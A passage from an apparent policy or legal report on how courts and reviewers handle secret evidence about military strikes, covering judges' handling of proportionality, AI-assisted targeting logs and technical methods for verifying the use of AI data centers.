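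The judges found the evidence about the missile insufficient. The satellite images of alleged launch sites were not clear enough, even with experts from both sides to explain them, and the United States had no fragments of the missile. A Kuwaiti officer said he had seen it pass overhead, but he made his statement ten years later and had seen neither the launch nor the impact. The Arabic version he signed did not include the missile's bearing. Shipping and defense publications had blamed Iran, but the judges did not know where they got their information. The judges repeated a warning from an earlier case that widespread reports may all come from a single source. The evidence about the mine was better, because mines found nearby had serial numbers matching Iranian ones, but the judges still called it "highly suggestive, but not conclusive."

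The United States said that Iran used the platforms to gather intelligence on passing ships, relay military communications and launch attacks by helicopter and small boat. It produced documents seized at Reshadat, which it said proved that Iran had monitored the *Sea Isle City* from the platforms two months before the missile hit it. It also pointed out that shipping companies had gone to some expense to avoid the platforms. Iran admitted having a few military personnel and some equipment there, but said they were protecting the platforms from Iraq. It accused the United States of mistranslating the documents and reading them out of context.

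The judges were "not sufficiently convinced" by the evidence for the American account of Reshadat. The United States offered no such evidence for Salman and Nasr, where its forces had been unable to board the platforms with the control centers. The judges concluded that the limited military presence and the evidence of communications did not justify treating the platforms as military installations.

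The judges would have rejected the claim of self-defense even if the American account of Reshadat had been true. The United States had complained to Iran repeatedly about mines and attacks on shipping but apparently never about military activity on the platforms. Its forces had also attacked one platform as a "target of opportunity," without identifying it as a target beforehand. Both facts suggested that the United States had not thought destroying the platforms was necessary, and the judges could establish them without secret intelligence.

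Any sharper images or intercepted messages that the United States chose to keep secret did not help its case. It also had a problem like Britain's in 1946, because Iran had controlled the area containing the alleged launch sites, but the judges gave it less latitude to rely on inferences. Judge Rosalyn Higgins objected in a separate opinion that the Court had never specified the standard of proof it was applying.

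The judgment does not establish how much military use makes a civilian facility a lawful target. The judges considered self-defense and a 1955 treaty on commerce. They did not apply Protocol I's definition of a military objective, which a mostly commercial platform could still meet. They also did not decide what American commanders had reasonably believed at the time. Three judges would have allowed a reasonableness test under the treaty's exception for essential security interests.

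Iran did not win its case either. In *U.S. attacks on Iranian oil platforms were not justifiable as self defence*, Bekker (2003) reports that the Court ruled by 14 votes to two that the attacks were an unlawful use of force but had not violated the treaty.

### Conclusions from a refusal

The same court was again cautious about secrets in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. Serbia had given records of its Supreme Defence Council to the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY), which let it withhold some passages from the public. Bosnia asked the International Court of Justice to demand the full text. The judges declined, partly because Bosnia already had extensive evidence from the tribunal. They noted Bosnia's suggestion that they could draw conclusions from the gaps, but did not say that they had drawn any. The Court's vice-president dissented, saying it should have done more to obtain the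 missing passages.

The European Court of Human Rights is more willing to hold secrecy against a government. Parties to the European Convention on Human Rights must help the court examine cases, and its judges can draw inferences if they do not. In 2013, the court found that Russia had broken this duty by withholding a classified decision to end an investigation into the 1940 Katyn massacre. On 9 July 2025, in a case brought by Ukraine and the Netherlands, it again found that Russia had failed to cooperate, and it held Russia responsible for many violations in Ukraine, including the shooting down of flight MH17. But Russia stopped being a party to the convention in September 2022, so the court cannot hear claims against it over the 2026 strikes on Ukrainian data centers.

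### Reviewing the investigation

In December 2006 Israel's Supreme Court ruled on the army's policy of killing suspected members of armed groups in the West Bank and Gaza. The judges set conditions for each attack rather than banning or approving the policy as a whole. The army needed well-founded information about each person and had to verify it carefully if there was doubt. It could not kill a suspect whom it could arrest without undue risk, and it had to weigh the expected harm to bystanders. After each attack, an independent inquiry had to examine whether the army had identified the right person and whether the circumstances justified the attack.

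An independent inquiry can read intelligence that the army will not publish, so the public at least learns that someone else has checked it. The value of that check depends on who does it. The special commission that examined a 2002 airstrike on Salah Shehadeh, a Hamas commander, was chaired by a retired judge, but its other two members had held senior security posts. The strike also killed more than a dozen other people. In 2011 the commission found that the harm to civilians had been disproportionate, but it blamed an intelligence failure and did not recommend prosecutions.

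In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the applicant to the European Court of Human Rights was an Afghan father whose sons, aged 12 and eight, died in an airstrike near Kunduz on 4 September 2009. Insurgents had hijacked two fuel tankers, which then became stuck on a sandbank. A German officer, Colonel K., had aircraft video of people around the tankers, and an informant repeatedly assured his staff by telephone that no civilians were there. The American pilots suggested flying low to scatter the crowd, but the colonel refused and had them drop two bombs.

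Nobody has established how many people died. Germany later paid $5,000 per person to the families of 91 dead and to 11 injured people, although its federal prosecutor thought the strike had probably killed or injured about 50.

The prosecutor had access to material that outsiders did not, including 164 folders from the defense ministry, the pilots' radio traffic and the aircraft's video, and he questioned the colonel. He concluded that the colonel had really believed that everyone at the tankers was an insurgent. He also considered whether that belief had objective grounds. It was nearly 2 a.m., the nearest village was at least 850 meters away, and the informant had been reliable a few days earlier. The prosecutor closed the case in April 2010, about five weeks after formally opening it.

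The father's lawyer had asked for the file four days before the case closed. In September he received permission to see the unclassified parts. He then asked a court in Düsseldorf to order a prosecution. The court rejected the request because he had not adequately discussed all the important evidence, including the radio traffic and the video. His submission also did not make clear which evidence he had been allowed to see. In Strasbourg, he argued that relatives could not effectively challenge a decision to close a case when the military's decision-making was classified.

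The European judges unanimously found no violation of the right to life, according to the court's press release, reprinted in Blätter's *Die deutschen Ermittlungen zum Kunduz-Angriff waren ausreichend* (2021). They held that the investigation had established the facts reliably enough to determine whether lethal force was legal. They were reviewing the investigation, so their judgment is not an independent finding that the colonel was right to order the strike. Verfassungsblog's *Tailoring the Jurisdiction of the ECHR* (2021) calls the finding of no violation unconvincing.

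This kind of review lets a state keep its secrets if it investigates properly, but the bereaved family still has to trust a prosecutor who works for the same state as the officer who ordered the strike. Germany may also let its courts examine more than most states do. Marchant writes that, for political reasons, Germany has to appear open about its military operations abroad, and that this has led to several court cases on the law of armed conflict.

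### Declining to judge

The owners of the al-Shifa factory in Khartoum, which US missiles destroyed in 1998, had less success in American courts. They first sought at least $50 million but had dropped the demand for money by the time their appeal reached the D.C. Circuit's nine participating judges in *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States of America* (2010). They asked for a declaration that the United States had broken international law by not compensating them for an attack that was "mistaken and not justified," and for officials to retract claims linking them to Osama bin Laden.

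The majority dismissed both claims under the political question doctrine, which leaves some decisions to the president and Congress. American courts can decide whether the government had legal authority to act, but not whether a military attack was wise. The judges would have had to invent a standard for when military action is justified before they could call this attack unjustified. The owners argued that they needed to prove only a mistake, but the majority said this would mean guessing what the president would have done with better information. The claim about the alleged link to bin Laden failed too, because that link was one of the government's reasons for the attack. Four of the nine judges agreed with the dismissal, but on the ground that the claims were too weak in law for a court to hear.

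The case therefore ended before the government had to produce the soil sample or any other evidence. The dismissal is not evidence that the factory made chemical weapons. The judges assumed for the appeal that the owners' allegations were true, and wrote that in refusing to call the attack mistaken, "we do not mean to imply that the contrary is true."

The owners pointed out that American courts review the government's grounds for detaining suspected enemies and for seizing property said to belong to terrorists. The majority replied that the Constitution gives courts a role in those cases but not in a decision to launch missiles at a foreign target. A foreign company may therefore be able to challenge the seizure of its bank account in court but not the bombing of its factory.

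When a court declines to judge a strike, it at least avoids giving outsiders unwarranted assurance. The majority warned that politicians could use the courts' reputation to make their own decisions look neutral. If judges had approved the strike after seeing only what the government chose to show them, the public might have taken their approval as proof.

In 2017 the same appeals court relied on this ruling to dismiss a lawsuit over a 2012 drone strike in Yemen that killed two men from the bin Ali Jaber family. Relatives also sued Germany, because the United States relays drone signals through its Ramstein air base there. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected their complaint on 15 July 2025. It accepted that Germany might have to protect people abroad if its connection to the strikes was close enough and there was a serious danger of systematic violations of international law, but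 it did not find that danger in this case. In June 2025 a British court rejected a challenge by the Palestinian organization Al-Haq to exports of F-35 parts that could reach Israel. It held that the decision belonged to ministers, who answer to Parliament.

People who asked only for documents have done slightly better. In 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the CIA could not refuse to confirm or deny having records on drone strikes, because the president and other officials had discussed the strikes publicly. In 2014 a federal appeals court in New York ordered the release of a Justice Department memo on killing Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen in Yemen, because officials had already revealed much of its legal reasoning. But the published version omitted most of the facts about al-Awlaki, so readers could assess the legal argument but not the intelligence. The CIA was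 later able to withhold nearly all of its records.

### Letting judges read the secrets

A court that needs secret evidence can sometimes arrange to read it in private. The ICTY worked out how to do so in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general. Croatia refused to hand over military documents and claimed that it alone could judge what its security required. In October 1997 the appeals judges ruled that a state could not simply refuse on national security grounds. The tribunal could order a state to produce documents, but if the state disobeyed, it could only report that to the UN Security Council. The tribunal later turned the approach into a rule, known as Rule 54 *bis*. In outline, the procedure works like this:

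1. The prosecution or defense identifies the documents it wants, explains why they matter to the case and shows that it has already tried to get the state's help.
2. The state may object that disclosure would harm its national security, and has to give its grounds.
3. The judges can hear the objection in private, without the party that asked for the documents.
4. They can let the state black out passages if a senior official signs a statement explaining why. They can also return the documents afterwards without keeping copies.

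The 1997 ruling also let a state, in exceptional cases, withhold a highly sensitive document that had little bearing on the trial. A minister would have to sign a statement that he had read the document and explain why it was not very relevant.

This procedure lets a judge test a claim of secrecy instead of accepting it. But a defendant cannot challenge a passage that he has not seen, and may not know that a blacked-out line would have helped him. Protecting documents can also keep evidence from other courts, as happened when Bosnia sought the Serbian defense council's records.

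Article 72 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), gives states more control. A state that fears disclosure would harm its security must first seek a compromise with the parties or the judges. It might persuade them to narrow the request, suggest another source, offer a summary, or propose a private hearing. If they cannot agree, the state must give specific reasons for refusing, unless those reasons would reveal the secret. If the judges decide that the evidence is relevant and necessary to establish guilt or innocence, they can hold further consultations, report a state that is not meeting its obligations, and infer that the disputed fact did or did not exist. They generally cannot order a state to release a document it holds and has withheld on security grounds.

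Judges can continue a trial without a withheld document by drawing an inference from its absence, but this may be hard to do fairly when the defendant is a commander whose own government is withholding the target file. An inference against him would punish him for his government's decision, while one in his favor would let a government protect its officers by hiding evidence. The judges must still acquit him if they have a reasonable doubt, so in practice secrecy will probably help him more often than it hurts him.

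Secrecy can also stop a trial. In June 2008 ICC judges halted their first trial, of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, because the prosecutor was withholding more than 200 documents that might have helped the defense. He had obtained them, mostly from the United Nations, on condition of confidentiality and could not show them even to the judges. The trial resumed only after the judges gained access to them.

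Britain uses special advocates, security-cleared lawyers appointed to represent a person excluded from a closed hearing. Parliament introduced them in 1997 for immigration cases involving national security, and in 2013 extended closed hearings to ordinary civil lawsuits. The government first has to persuade a judge that disclosure would damage national security and that a closed hearing is in the interests of justice. The special advocate can discuss the case with the excluded person before reading the secret evidence, but afterwards generally needs the court's permission to communicate with them. In the closed hearing, the advocate challenges the evidence and argues for disclosing more of it. The judge may order the government to provide a summary, and can write both an open and a closed judgment.

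An advocate whose only job is to find fault with the evidence may notice a weakness that a judge would miss. But the advocate might read that a man was at a certain house on a certain night and have no way to ask him where he was. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that detained terrorism suspects must know enough about the allegations against them to give their advocates effective instructions.

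British judges have heard closed evidence about airstrikes. Campaign Against Arms Trade, a British group, tried to stop arms sales to Saudi Arabia over its bombing of Yemen. In 2017 the High Court ruled for the government after open and closed hearings, partly because officials had seen information that the campaigners had not. Two years later the Court of Appeal found that the government had acted unlawfully because it had not tried to determine whether earlier Saudi strikes had broken the law of armed conflict.

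### One strike and three kinds of certainty

A ruling that clears an officer or goes against a government is not necessarily a finding about the target, though news of it is easily mistaken for one. The attacker's certainty, the proof needed against a state and the proof needed for a conviction concern different questions, and doubt affects each differently.

| | Before the attack | Claim between states | Criminal trial |
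| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | The commander | International judges | Criminal judges |
| What they must decide | Whether the building is a military objective | Whether a state broke the law or had a valid justification | Whether the accused committed a crime with the required intent or knowledge |
| How sure they must be | Reasonably sure, depending on the circumstances | No fixed level, but higher for graver charges | Sure beyond reasonable doubt |
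| Effect of doubt | The attacker must presume that a normally civilian building is civilian | The side with the burden of proof loses the point | The accused goes free |

The International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence for the genocide charge against Serbia, but it has not set a single standard for all claims between states. In a criminal trial, the crime charged determines how much a commander must have known. The German prosecutor decided that one possible war crime at Kunduz required the colonel to have been certain that the strike would cause excessive civilian harm. The father argued that the prosecutor should also have investigated negligent manslaughter, because the colonel might have carelessly assumed that no civilians were present.

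Suppose an army destroys a data center after two independent informants report that it is running the enemy's targeting software. Analysts checked the reports the night before the strike and found nothing to contradict them. Suppose also that this makes the commander reasonably certain, and that the expected civilian harm is not excessive.

The attacking state later pleads self-defense before the International Court of Justice. Its commander chose the target carefully, but the state will not identify its informants and offers only satellite images of an ordinary building. As in the Oil Platforms case, the state bears the burden of proof, and the judges are not convinced that the target was a legitimate military one. They rule against the state that attacked the data center.

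A prosecutor then charges the commander with deliberately attacking a civilian object. Surviving disks contain a clinic's records but do not show what else was running in the building. Under the *Galić* approach, the prosecutor would also have to rule out a reasonable mistake about the target. The prosecutor cannot do this without the file, and the judges acquit. Neither the acquittal nor the earlier judgment against the state establishes whether the army's software was in the building.

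The result between the states might also depend on how the claim is worded. If the injured state alleged only that the attack broke the rule against attacking civilian objects, it would normally have to prove that the data center was civilian. The attacker's secrecy would then help the attacker, unless the judges were willing to draw inferences from its refusal to disclose the file.

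## Experiments on how people judge strikes and AI advice

Judges who obtain an attacker's whole file still have to disregard what they know about how the strike turned out. They may also have to decide whether the civilian harm the commander expected was excessive, although no treaty sets a numerical limit. Researchers have tested how well people do both by giving lawyers, officers, students and members of the public written accounts of imaginary attacks.

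### Knowing how the strike turned out

Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*, tested whether people can ignore the outcome when they judge a military decision. They used three scenarios, one of them inspired by the 2009 bombing of fuel tankers near Kunduz. Participants who read the same scenario got the same facts, except that some were told no civilians had died and others were told civilians had. Under the reasonable-commander standard, both groups should have given the same answers.

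In *How do you judge tough military decisions?* (Furze, 2019), Levy says that participants in every group tended to call the attack unlawful if civilians had died and lawful if none had. Psychologists call this outcome bias.

Suppose commanders have good evidence that a certain kind of building has only a 1 in 20 chance of containing civilians, and the law permits an attack at that risk. Out of 20 such attacks, about one will kill civilians. All 20 decisions are equally lawful, but a reviewer with outcome bias is likely to condemn the one that killed civilians. The same reviewer may also excuse a reckless commander who destroyed a building without checking it and happened to kill nobody.

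Broude and Levy compared four groups: Israeli students with field combat experience, Israeli students without it, students in Melbourne, and officers of the Australian Defence Force. The Israeli students with combat experience were the least affected by the outcome, and the Australian officers also did comparatively well. Furze reports this order but not how far apart the groups were. Broude and Levy write only that people with operational experience "may be less prone" to the bias than legal experts. The difference between the two Israeli groups is the most informative, because both were students in the same country. But they weren't randomly assigned to combat, so they may have differed in other ways too.

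Levy does not conclude that officers should judge other officers. She points out that experienced decision-makers can be overconfident, and that people who expect to be judged in hindsight take fewer risks, which could make a commander too cautious. She suggests showing military investigators cases that ended well as well as cases that ended badly. An investigating body could also have reviewers write their assessment of the file before they learn the result, though this would be impossible after a strike as well known as the one on the school in Minab.

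Real reviewers also have a better reason than Broude and Levy's participants to pay attention to the outcome. The participants had all the facts they were supposed to use, but a reviewer's file may be incomplete, and unexpected deaths can be a sign that a report is missing.

### How many deaths are too many

*The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) tested whether experts agree on proportionality. The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. A law journal later published the study as *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020).

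Every participant read about two possible attacks in the same war. Country B has invaded country A without justification, and after two weeks of heavy losses, A's army has a chance to bomb a military target. In one scenario, the target is B's military headquarters, and bombing it would seriously damage B's ability to run the war. In the other, it is a relatively small airbase, and B has two more. Both targets are close to densely populated areas, and there is no less harmful way to gain the same advantage. The chance to attack will probably be gone tomorrow.

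Participants first said whether the target was legitimate. Those who said it was could then answer that the attack was permissible only if it put no civilians at risk, that it was permissible with almost any number of civilian deaths, or that it was permissible up to a number of deaths that they had to name. They could also decline to answer.

The experts mostly agreed about the targets. Among the academics, 91% accepted the headquarters as a legitimate target, as did 97% of the officers and 74% of the public. The experts were also less likely than the public to choose either extreme, zero deaths or almost any number, but the numbers they named still varied enormously.

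| Group | Headquarters: median limit | Headquarters: middle half of answers | Airbase: median limit | Airbase: middle half of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Academics | 125 deaths | 50 to 500 | 50 deaths | 15 to 100 |
| Officers | 50 deaths | 30 to 200 | 50 deaths | 20 to 100 |
| Public | 47.5 deaths | 10 to 100 | 40 deaths | 12 to 100 |

If a commander had expected to kill 200 civilians at the headquarters, at least a quarter of these academics would have said that was at least four times too many, while at least another quarter would have allowed 500 deaths. Even the academics at the 40th and 60th percentiles set limits 100 deaths apart, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy* (2019).

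Only 66 academics and 99 officers named a number for the headquarters, so these figures come from fewer people than the headline totals. Samples this small make the exact medians uncertain, but with a range of 50 to 500, a larger sample would be unlikely to show agreement.

Nationality explains some of the spread. American academics and officers allowed more deaths than the others and agreed less with one another. Statman and colleagues proposed a lenient test of reliability: the middle half of a group's answers should span no more than the group's median. No group passed it for both targets. For the headquarters, the span was 1.15 times the median among academics from outside the United States and 5.43 times the median among American officers. In an article by CFHU, a charity that supports the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, Statman said that Israeli officers were far less tolerant of civilian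 casualties than "their international counterparts," but the study compared them only with Americans.

Combat experience made no real difference to the officers' answers. That does not contradict Broude and Levy, who measured whether people ignored an irrelevant fact, the outcome. An officer could be very good at ignoring the outcome and still set a limit ten times higher than another officer would.

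### What reviewers can still agree on

*In Bello Proportionality*, a follow-up by three of the study's researchers, argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance. But experts agree when expected deaths are very few or very many compared with the military value. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan conclude that courts would rarely be justified in convicting a soldier for disproportionate harm, and that reviewers can reliably condemn only glaring cases.

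Mordechai Kremnitzer, in a response published with the study, attributes part of the disagreement to the scenarios. Participants had to judge for themselves how much the headquarters was worth, so two people could have applied the same moral standard and named different numbers. An actual target file might describe the advantage more precisely, which would remove one source of disagreement among reviewers. He also suggests that officials ask how many of their own civilians' deaths they would accept if the enemy stood to gain a similar advantage. Officials in Russia and Ukraine could draw on experience to answer, since each country has bombed the other's data centers.

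Another response, by the law professor Amichai Cohen, focuses on the process rather than the number. Cohen argues that proportionality protects civilians mainly by obliging commanders to take precautions before an attack and to investigate afterwards. According to him, international courts have convicted people of disproportionate attacks only where the attacker had also failed to take precautions. A reviewer can check most of these steps against dated records, so two reviewers who would never agree on a number may still agree that, for example, nobody asked which hospitals used a data center.

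Experts' judgments do respond to the facts. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016), in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, questioned 331 lawyers and legal academics about targeted killings and found that legally relevant facts changed their views on proportionality. Likewise, the experts in the later study allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the airbase, which the public did not reliably do. But the Israel Democracy Institute reports that ideology affected experts' judgments. This matters for strikes in a continuing war, when it may be hard to find a reviewer with no view of the belligerents.

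Professional judges may do better in some respects. Anne van Aaken reports in *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis* that the wording of a case had little effect on judges weighing rights against public interests. But those judges were applying constitutional law, where they have far more precedents to follow than they do for airstrikes.

Whether the public will believe a reviewer is a separate problem. Experiments in *Law wars* (Krebs, 2020) suggest that describing events in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict in legal terms provokes backlash and anger. So an investigator who wants both sides to accept that a data center was running a hospital's systems might do better to publish that finding separately from any accusation of a war crime.

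None of these experiments tested the hardest questions about data centers. Both of Statman's targets were obviously military, so participants did not have to weigh doubtful evidence about a building's use. They were also told to ignore injuries and damage to infrastructure. A strike on an empty data center at night might kill nobody at the site but cut off several hospitals, and experts have even less guidance for weighing that harm than for weighing deaths. Although the scenarios described an urgent decision, participants were answering a questionnaire and were not under attack.

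### Advice from a machine

An AI system's recommendation becomes part of the information available to the commander, just as an analyst's report does. Whether it makes the commander's belief more reasonable depends on how accurate the system has been with similar targets and on whether anything else in the file contradicted it. People can misjudge such advice through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when there is good reason to doubt it, or through algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it came from a machine.

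In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested whether people are averse to AI advice or rely on it too much. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from either a human or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew the most. If officers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course on AI could make some of them more trusting of it. But the participants were members of the public, and identifying an aircraft is much simpler than deciding whether a data center serves an army. The AI system also didn't give a written argument for its advice, as a language model can.

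A casualty estimate on a screen may also influence the person reading it. Statman and colleagues told some participants that the army expected an attack to kill about 30 civilians, to test whether this changed the limits they set. They report that it influenced the academics and the public but not the officers. The figures in their appendix are less decisive. At any given number of deaths, academics who had seen the estimate were 1.6 times as likely as the others to refuse to go higher, so they tended to set lower limits. But the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard error in the appendix, runs from about 0.85 to 3.0, which includes 1, the value for no effect. For officers the ratio was 0.97, with an interval of about 0.5 to 1.8. The officers may have been influenced as much as the academics, or neither group may have been influenced.

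In any single case, a commander who follows correct advice after careful thought looks the same as one who would have followed any advice, but the difference can show over many cases. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, the reviewing officer approves 98, and later investigation finds that ten of the 100 were wrong. The officer must have approved at least eight of the wrong ones. The approval rate alone would not reveal this, because an officer should approve nearly everything an excellent system recommends. Establishing which recommendations were wrong may take years in a war. In training, an army can test its officers sooner by planting false recommendations and counting how many they catch.

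Buzatu estimates how many people a serious review would require. She halves the roughly 1,000 targets that US forces reportedly struck in Iran in 24 hours, to allow for exaggeration, and assumes that a reviewer spends 15 to 30 minutes on each. Reviewing 500 recommendations would take 125 to 250 hours, or about 16 to 32 people working eight-hour shifts, without counting commanders, lawyers or second opinions. Public reports do not describe a review staff of that size. She acknowledges that this does not prove there was none, and planners may have reviewed many of the targets before the war began. Outsiders can use a calculation like this to ask a government how many reviewers it had, but they cannot use it to judge how carefully anyone reviewed a particular building.

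### What a log can show

Software can record a decision in more detail than most people would think to write down. Suppose a system recommends a commercial data center as a target at 2:02 p.m., with a confidence score of 87%. An officer opens the recommendation at 2:05, reads two of the five attached reports, and approves it at 2:11.

If the log is genuine, it records what the system showed the officer and what else the officer could have opened with one click. That is valuable evidence under the reasonable-commander standard. If one of the three unopened reports said that the army had moved its work elsewhere, the officer could hardly claim that this information was not reasonably available.

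The score is weaker evidence than it looks. A reviewer would first have to find out whether the 87% is the probability that the building is a data center, which nobody disputes, or the probability that an army is using it. Even if it refers to military use, it means little unless about 87% of the system's past recommendations with that score proved correct. A good overall record isn't enough, because if most of the system's targets were tanks, it could still have been wrong about nearly every data center.

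The six minutes are also ambiguous, because the officer may have spent them reading or answering the telephone. The time needed to read the screen also varies, from perhaps one minute for someone who had studied the site all week to an hour for someone seeing it for the first time. The log gives the maximum time the officer could have spent reading that screen, and a very low maximum is suspicious if the officer had no other source. Officers who know that investigators will read the logs may also leave a page open longer or click on every report without reading it.

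Buzatu argues that real human judgment requires access to the basis for a recommendation, a view of its uncertainty, enough time, the authority to refuse, and a traceable record of who reviewed what. To reconstruct the decision about this data center, an investigator would need at least:

- the recommendation exactly as the officer saw it, with any warnings, and the version of the software that produced it;
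- the reports and images behind it, with their dates, including any that the system had but did not display;
- what reached the officer by other routes, such as analysts' briefings, legal advice, a no-strike list or a telephone call;
- the officer's reasons, written before the strike, covering the evidence of military use, the expected advantage, the expected civilian harm and the alternatives;
- any later information that could have led someone to cancel the attack;
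- the system's results on comparable targets, and the officer's record of rejecting its recommendations.

If the system includes a language model, the investigator needs the saved text of its answer, since asking the same question again may produce a different one, especially after an update. The investigator also has to check the model's explanation against the underlying reports, because a fluent explanation doesn't prove how the model reached its recommendation.

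The officer's written reasons are the best available evidence of whether a person weighed the advice. "Approved, 87%" suggests that nobody did. A note that the officer asked for a third source because two of the reports came from the same informant is much better evidence of judgment, since the officer had to understand the material to write it. An army that wanted credit for such notes would have to keep them outside the unit that carried out the strike, with a reliable record of when they were written, because anyone can write a thoughtful reason after seeing the result.

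## Technical ways to show what an AI facility is used for

A log can record what an officer knew about a data center, but outsiders also need to know what the data center was doing. Researchers have proposed ways to find out, mostly for checking international agreements that would limit dangerous AI. In those proposals, a state or company cooperates with inspectors to prove it is obeying the rules. The owner of a civilian data center might also want to prove how it was used in wartime, but would have to convince an enemy, possibly after the building had been destroyed.

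### An early proposal

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check whether anyone had used a large number of AI chips to train a forbidden model. It has four parts:

1. Each chip's built-in software occasionally saves a copy of the part of the model it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
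3. Inspectors take a random sample of chips and check that retraining from the record would reproduce the saved copies.
4. Governments track chips from the factory onward, so that nobody can train on chips the inspectors don't know about.

The developer would give inspectors fingerprints, which are short codes computed from the model's files, and the two sides would do the checking together under tight security. The developer would not have to publish the model.

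Shavit compared the problem to nuclear enrichment, in which the same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. He saw no easily observable difference between training a model for social benefit and training one for crime, because both use the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. His proposal also did not cover small training runs or the use of copied models elsewhere, and military work might easily involve either.

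Later surveys added more methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, covers only computing that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. It separates checking that a data center's declared uses are true from checking that there are no undeclared ones. That distinction also matters after a strike, because one verified military job is enough to show that an army was using a building, but showing that no army was using it means accounting for all the computing done there.

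### What is visible from outside

Satellite images can show a building's size, power lines and cooling equipment, and infrared images can show its heat. Governments already have such images, and taking them exposes no customer's files. But in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect that images will seldom distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and may not distinguish them from other industrial buildings. An operator can also put machines underground or in a building that looks like something else.

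A power meter gives more detail. Training repeats the same cycle of calculations many times, so the power used by the chips tends to rise and fall in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a data center that runs several jobs behind one meter:

*total power = main training run + smaller training runs + fine-tuning runs*

Fine-tuning means adjusting a finished model for a particular task. The study compares this total with the total when the data center uses the main share of its power to run a model rather than train one. The smaller jobs have their own rhythms, which makes the main job's rhythm harder to find. The equation has no term for the customer, so the total would stay the same if an army's training run replaced a hospital's run of the same kind and size.

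For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), researchers also recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip in 930 five-second samples while it ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their software distinguished training, running a model and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The researchers then disguised training as running a model in four ways. An improved detector caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, without having been given examples of the disguise being tested.

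These are laboratory results for one chip, and a real operator could try other disguises. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) comes closer to the problem of false declarations, because its recordings include bursts of training hidden in periods the operator had supposedly declared as serving users. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings from the chip's own software instead of a sensor. Of its 93 training jobs, 59 were disguised as something else. Software readings are easier to collect, but an operator can fake or replay them.

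All these experiments classify computing work by type. An army choosing targets and a shop answering customers may both be running a language model, so even a perfect detector would put them in the same category.

### Counting the chips

Inspectors can enter a data center, count its AI chips and compare their serial numbers with a register. Cameras can then show whether anybody moves chips in or out. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes on-site inspection as an established way to check where exported chips have gone. An operator could defeat a count by keeping some chips off the register or in another building.

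Timing signals could also help to prove where a chip is. Servers at known locations would send the chip a signal and time its signed reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within five milliseconds can't be more than 500 kilometers from the server. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this method would take two to four years to develop. Someone who extracted the chip's secret signing key could send the reply from a different place. Even if the key stayed secret, the method could not show which of two data centers in the same city held the chip.

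An inventory shows how much computing a building can do. On Alcala and Nasu's broad view of purpose, that capacity might help to make the building a lawful target, but on the strict view it proves very little. Baker and colleagues accept that an adversary could use declared inventories to choose targets, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. That precedent may not reassure owners of civilian data centers, because the bases were already military objectives.

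### Watching the network

A network tap is a device that reads data as it passes through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one that would cover every link between a data center and the outside world. The tap computes fingerprints of the traffic and passes on only the fingerprints, while the operator keeps the data. If inspectors later want to check a job, the operator brings the data to a separate, secure computer cluster. The inspectors confirm that the data matches the fingerprints, then rerun the job and check whether the same inputs produce the same outputs.

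The fingerprints stop the operator from substituting harmless data after the event. They do not help if some traffic bypassed the tap, and the design depends on someone else having searched the site for hidden communication equipment. Others would also have to judge whether the computing was legal.

If a tap also recorded addresses, it might show that a defense ministry's network was exchanging large amounts of data with the building. That would be direct evidence of a military customer, but an army could avoid leaving such evidence by connecting through a commercial company. Taps between the chips inside the building would reveal more about the work being done. Baker and colleagues write that the strongest version would require manufacturers to redesign equipment, and that taps are of little use on encrypted traffic unless the operator shares the key.

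### Signed statements from the hardware

Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about what it is or what it is running. In outline, it works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in the chip.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software is an approved version.
3. It computes fingerprints of the program and the model it loads, and signs them with the key.
4. An inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the declared program and model.

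A secure chip with the necessary features can prove that it ran the declared program without revealing the program to anyone who doesn't already have it. Nvidia and other chip makers have built or announced these features, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used some of them in a pilot to test AI models confidentially.

Existing chips are probably not secure enough to convince an enemy of what a facility is used for. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security features of this kind. An operator that extracted a chip's signing key could sign false statements about its jobs. The operator could also present the genuine statements about civilian jobs and delete the others. Baker and colleagues outline a system that would make chips record every job, but it is still a proposal.

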